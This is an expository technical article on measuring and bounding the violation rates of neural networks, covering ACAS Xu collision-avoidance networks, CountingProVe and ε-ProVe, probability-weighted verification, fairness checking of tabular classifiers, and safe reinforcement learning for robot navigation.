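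An attacker can make changes that the measured parameters don't cover. Li, Rimanic and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10° and brightness shifts of up to 10%, and 56.8% of images survived. When the attacker could also add a pixel change of Euclidean length 0.05, which averages less than a quarter of a grey level per colour value, survival fell to 29.6%. A V of zero over rotation and brightness would not rule out this weakness, because the added change produces images that rotation and brightness shifts alone cannot.

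Robustness within one family of image changes carries over to some natural changes outside it. A TSS network trained on blur, shifts, brightness and contrast classified 67.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under severe corruptions such as fog, snow and frost, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, 21.9% against 18.3%, and a network trained with a data-augmentation method that provides no certificates did better than both, at 25.7%.

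## When is the violation rate informative for control and tabular networks?

A network that steers an aircraft or predicts a person's income often has between five and a few dozen inputs. These inputs are meaningful quantities, and a tester can name a sensible range for each. This makes the violation rate V easier to estimate and interpret than it is for pixel inputs, but V still depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

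### Five numbers about two aircraft

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the system scores every possible advisory in the current situation and issues the best one. Researchers trained small networks to approximate the scores because the full system takes up a lot of memory.

The benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading and the two speeds. *MUC-G4* (2025) lists the five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5° a second) and a strong left or right turn (3° a second). The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

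Most work on violation rates uses a property called φ2. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives the input limits, in physical units, of a companion property that covers the same region as φ2. The intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second (66 km/h), while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second (1,260 km/h) or more. The two directions can take any value.

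φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score. Since low scores are good, a violation means that the network rates "clear of conflict" as the worst of its five options although the intruder is slow and far away. The likely result is a needless turn, so the violation rate for φ2 is not a probability of collision.

Yes-or-no verification of these networks is now fairly routine. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 contest allowed tools 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems.

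### CountingProVe

Exact counting takes much longer. In their 2023 experiments, Marzari and colleagues needed between 196 and 234 minutes for each of three small networks with two inputs. All the networks with five or ten inputs that they tried, including the ACAS Xu ones, reached the 24-hour limit without an answer. Their approximate method, CountingProVe, works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the box and keep those that violate the property.
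2. Cut the box at the median of these violations along one coordinate, so that each part holds about half of them.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which part to keep.
4. Repeat with the other coordinates in turn until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
5. Multiply the violating volume in that box by 2^s, where s is the number of cuts, and by a safety factor 2^(−β). Divide by the volume of the original box.
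6. Do all of this t times and report the smallest result as a lower bound on V.

The bound does not depend on how well the cuts divide the violations. Wherever a cut is made, a violating input survives the coin toss with probability one half, so it survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s). On average, the final box holds 2^(−s) of the violating volume, and the estimate averages exactly 2^(−β)V. By Markov's inequality, one run overestimates V with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t independent estimates exceeds V only if all of them do, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

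Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−7), or 99.2%. For an upper bound, they run the method on the acceptable inputs and subtract the result from 100%. Each bound can fail with probability up to 0.8%, so both hold with probability at least 98.4%.

The two-input network with the violating triangle shows why cutting at the median matters. Its violations are the points with x₂ < 0.8x₁, so V is 40%, and the median of x₁ among them is 0.707. A cut at the median leaves violations with an area of 0.2 on each side, and doubling that area gives 40% whichever side the coin flip selects. A cut at 0.5 would give 20% or 60%. The average would still be 40%, but the smallest of many runs would be 20%, which is a correct but loose lower bound.

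### What the counts say about φ2

The table compares CountingProVe with two faster methods on five of the ACAS Xu networks. The last two columns come from Marzari and colleagues' later paper on enumerating safe regions, in which they also estimated each rate from a million uniform draws.

| Network | CountingProVe's range for V (about 4 hours) | Certified safe by ε-ProVe (under 30 seconds) | V from a million draws (about half a second) |
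|---|---|---|---|
| 2_1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 97.47% | 0.75% |
| 2_7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 95.69% | 2.65% |
| 3_3 | 0% to 2.54% | 100% | 0% |
| 4_9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 99.62% | 0.15% |
| 5_7 | 1.75% to 5.15% | 96.15% | 2.80% |

One promised use of counting violations was to rank networks, but CountingProVe's results for φ2 cannot rank any two of them, because all 34 published ranges include a violation rate of 2.4%. This is true even for network 3_3, which a formal verifier showed to have no violations.

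The upper bounds are the main problem. The safety factor lowers every estimate by at least 1.4%. That hardly matters for a violation rate V of 2.65%, but it lowers the estimate for the 97.35% of acceptable inputs by 1.3 percentage points, which is half of V.

Plain sampling is much more precise here. For network 2_7, a million draws give a standard error of 0.016 percentage points, so the 99% interval is about 1/35 as wide as CountingProVe's, which is narrow enough to tell 2_7 from 5_7. A rate of 2% in five dimensions can be measured without a counting algorithm.

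### ε-ProVe and the location of safe inputs

Sampling gives the size of the violating set but not its location. ε-ProVe, the tool from the group's second paper, returns a list of boxes. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and labels the box safe if all of them are acceptable and unsafe if all are violations. Otherwise it splits the box and tests each part the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum side length ε (not the radius of a ball here).

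By Wilks' lemma, there are enough draws to conclude with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each safe box is in violation, for up to 10,000 boxes at once.

On network 2_1, ε-ProVe certified 97.47% of the region with 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, while sampling estimated that 99.25% was acceptable. This gives a poor bound on V, showing only that it is below about 3%, four times the sampled rate. The list of boxes is the useful output, although Marzari and colleagues point out in their RF-ProVe paper that ε-ProVe often returns so many small boxes that people can hardly interpret them, and can run out of memory.

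The group also tested networks that steer a robot without a map, with 22 inputs and five possible actions. The property forbids an unsafe action in a risky situation, such as an obstacle ahead. For one network, ε-ProVe certified 64.72% of the region in a minute, and sampling estimated that 67.59% satisfied the property. For another, the figures were 52.95% and 55.93%.

### The coverage factor

ε-ProVe comes with a theorem about how much of the acceptable set it finds. If that set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, the tool returns at least a share

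((k − 2)/k)^d

of its volume. The reason is that the tool's boxes lie on a grid with spacing ε. A box that does not line up with the grid can lose part of a cell at each end, so along a side of length kε at least k − 2 whole cells remain. The losses multiply over the d coordinates.

With k = 10, each side keeps at least 80% of its length, so the guaranteed share of the volume is 0.33 for 5 inputs, 0.007 for 22 and about 10^−298 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

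In practice ε-ProVe found about 95% of the acceptable volume with 22 inputs, so the theorem is far too pessimistic for these networks. The theorem also requires many more draws than the experiments used, because the share of violations that a safe box may hide has to be smaller than the volume of one grid cell, ε^d. If k is 10 in a box with sides of length 1, ε is at most 0.1, and the tool would need about 1.6 million draws in each box with 5 inputs, instead of 3,500, and about 10^23 with 22 inputs. At the published settings, the coverage theorem therefore gives no guarantee for either ACAS Xu or the robot.

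### What a clean sample rules out

Low dimension helps in a way that does not depend on any of these tools. Suppose that none of a million uniform draws violates the property, so that V is below 7 in a million with 99.9% confidence. In the half-space model with equal weights, that puts a lower limit on the distance to the nearest violation, as a share of the box's radius:

| Inputs | Example | No violation within |
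|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 90% of the radius |
| 9 | Rocket-landing controller | 75% |
| 22 | Robot navigation | 51% |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 image | 4.5% |
| 150,528 | 224 by 224 colour image | 0.65% |

A sample with no violations is therefore fairly good evidence about the worst case too for an ACAS Xu network, but almost no evidence for a network that takes photographs as input. The model can fail even in five dimensions, since a small pocket of violations may sit near the centre, but a yes-or-no verifier can usually search the whole box for such a pocket within a couple of minutes.

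### Encounters are not spread evenly

A five-dimensional box is no more likely than a 3,072-dimensional one to match the inputs that occur in use. The φ2 region covers an unusual situation, in which the drone flies faster than the speed of sound at sea level and the intruder flies more slowly than most aeroplanes can. Sampling uniformly over the networks' full input range gives half of all intruders a speed above 600 feet per second (660 km/h), far faster than light aircraft and helicopters fly. It also puts the intruder within 1 km as often as between 17 and 18 km, although the outer ring has 35 times the area.

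These mismatches can reverse a ranking of networks. In the invented example below, two networks have different violation rates for three bands of intruder speed, and encounters are spread evenly within each band.

| Intruder speed (feet per second) | Share of volume | Share of encounters | Network A fails | Network B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 | 25% | 80% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 300 to 600 | 25% | 15% | 1% | 0.5% |
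| 600 to 1,200 | 50% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Weighted by volume | | | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Weighted by encounters | | | 0.43% | 2.5% |

In use, B fails almost six times as often as A because its mistakes involve the slow aircraft it often encounters, even though B looks more than twice as safe by volume.

If every part of the region is between c and K times as likely in use as under the uniform distribution, a network with violation rate V has a real failure rate between c × V and K × V. If one network's V is more than K/c times another's, its real failure rate must also be higher. In the example, c is 0.1 and K is 3.2, so the ratio has to exceed 32 to guarantee the order. The sampled φ2 rates above zero range from 0.15% to 2.80%, a factor of about 19, so even the best and worst of those networks could rank in the opposite order under weights like these.

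For a controller, the weight each input should get also depends on the network. A network that turns away early gets close to an intruder less often than one that turns late, so the two receive different inputs even in the same airspace. A fair comparison would simulate each network in traffic and count the outcomes, or at least record which states each one reaches.

### Weighting the boxes

Replacing volume with probability takes little extra work when a network has few input variables. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space into boxes and uses linear relaxation to decide which boxes are wholly acceptable or wholly violating. Adding up the probabilities of the decided boxes under a stated distribution gives sound lower and upper bounds on the failure rate.

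Their algorithm processes the most probable undecided boxes first, so it spends little time on inputs that rarely occur. It also handles correlated inputs. For correlated normal variables, an extra linear layer in front of the network turns independent normal variables into correlated ones. On an ACAS Xu robustness study, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

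Sound bounds can rank networks that CountingProVe could not. Li and colleagues bounded the safe probability of nine ACAS Xu networks under Gaussian inputs. Network 1_6 was safe with probability at least 98.5%, while networks 3_1, 3_6 and 4_7 were safe with probability at most 97.2%, 98.2% and 97.9%, respectively. Network 1_6 is therefore certain to be safer than the other three, provided that the Gaussian distribution is the right one. They describe a violation as the network choosing "clear of conflict", which differs from the usual φ2, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the table above. A baseline that halves the longest side of each box did not finish any of the nine networks within two hours.

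For ACAS Xu, a tester can also avoid the networks altogether. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the original tables as decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that test one bit at a time. A tester can check properties exactly on these graphs, including properties that relate several inputs to one another. Counting the solutions of a decision diagram takes time proportional to its size, so an exact violation count should be fast too.

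### Tables of people

Networks that predict income or credit risk take rows of a table. They seem to have few inputs, but treating the columns as a box causes problems that don't arise with inputs like aircraft speeds.

Many combinations of input values are impossible, such as a day whose lowest temperature is above its highest. If age runs from 18 to 68 and years of work since turning 18 run from 0 to 50, half of the box describes people who have worked for longer than they have been adults.

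The problem is worse for categorical columns. A column such as occupation, with ten possible values, usually becomes ten inputs, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. Only 10 of the 1,024 combinations of ten 0s and 1s are valid, and a uniform draw from the box gives ten fractions, which is never valid. Boetius and colleagues avoid this by splitting on whether the category has a given value. For whole-number inputs such as age, they round the cuts. To exclude impossible rows, they divide the probability that a row is both possible and a failure by the probability that it is possible.

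Research on fairness has dealt with the choice of distribution most openly, perhaps because it can't avoid it. A common requirement is that a program should approve members of a disadvantaged group at a rate of at least, say, 85% of the rate for everybody else. This rule compares probabilities that depend on the population, so no single input can violate it and it has no worst-case version.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires a population model, a small program that generates random people. Its tool, FairSquare, finds boxes of inputs that all get the same decision and adds up their volumes, weighted by the population's density. In the introductory example, a program decides whom to hire from college rank and years of experience, without using ethnicity. The population model gives minority applicants colleges ranked five places lower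 on average. FairSquare showed that the ratio of minority to majority hiring rates was below 0.9, and that multiplying the weight on experience by five raised it above 0.9.

They then trained 11 small classifiers on income data, made versions of two of them adjusted to favour women, and tested all 13 under three population models. To pass, a classifier had to give women high-salary decisions at more than 85% of the rate for men.

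| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Correlated features | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Correlated features, with a rule excluding impossible rows | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When features are independent, every decided program is trivially fair, because sex has no connection with the inputs that the program reads. Women and men then get the same distribution of inputs and so the same rate of high salaries. Six of the same programs were unfair once the model included the correlations in the data. A uniform box assumes that features are independent and that every value is equally common, so all of them would have passed a test based on volume.

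The tools differ mainly in how they compute the probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, which samples people from the population model until a concentration inequality settles the answer. Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can in theory be wrong, but the chance of error was set so low that this had essentially no effect. Justicia, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), translates the question into a version of logical satisfiability in which some variables are random. Boetius and colleagues took under a minute to solve FairSquare problems that FairSquare itself could not solve in 15 minutes.

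All of them depend on the population model being right. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish such a model, based for instance on census data, and that organisations would have to verify their programs against it. That seems feasible for a table with a dozen columns but hard to imagine for photographs.

### Do lower rates go with fewer collisions?

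Robot navigation allows a direct test of V because a simulator can count crashes. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained a small wheeled robot to reach goals using 11 distance readings and the goal's relative position. A typical property is that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front of it.

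They used the violation rate as a penalty during training. Whenever the robot entered a risky situation covered by a property, they sampled inputs from that property's region and subtracted the share of violations from the reward. Sampling was accurate enough for this. With 100 samples, the average rate over three properties was 76.0%, compared with 76.5% by exact verification, and the estimate took 0.05 seconds instead of more than two and a half minutes.

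They then tested the best networks in an environment none had trained in. All four methods build on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training | Goals reached | Collision score | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Hard limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Penalty for the violation rate | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |

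The four methods rank in the same order on the collision and violation scores, although the last two are too close to tell apart. This is the clearest evidence here that a lower violation measure goes with fewer failures. But the violation score only rises when the robot gets into a risky situation, so it already reflects where the robot goes.

Rates over the fixed property boxes, which ignore where the robot goes, were less informative. In the training environment with fixed obstacles, the rates for the three main properties sum to 1.24 for plain PPO, 1.21 for the collision penalty and for the hard limit, and 1.11 for the violation penalty. Plain PPO had more collisions there than the others, but its summed rate was almost the same. With moving obstacles, the sums separated plain PPO (1.0) from the rest (0.31 to 0.44).

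The boxes are probably part of the reason. In the property about an obstacle in front, the forward reading is short and the other ten can take any value independently. A wall ahead would shorten the neighbouring readings too, but in a uniform draw both neighbours are below a fifth of their range only 4% of the time, so most of the volume corresponds to a thin pole in random surroundings.

Later work relies more on where violations occur and which states the robot visits. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also samples regions around unsafe states to compute its training penalty. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) lists the unsafe regions near states where collisions happened during training, removes them from the set of allowed states, and builds a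 safety filter that keeps the robot in the remaining states.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) evaluates the states that a trained robot passes through instead of using a uniform distribution over states. It checks each state for every sensor error of up to 0.01 and reports the share of states that pass, separately for runs that reached the goal and runs that ended in a collision. Each state counts as often as the robot visits it. Because each check is worst-case, the score needs no assumption about how sensor errors are distributed.
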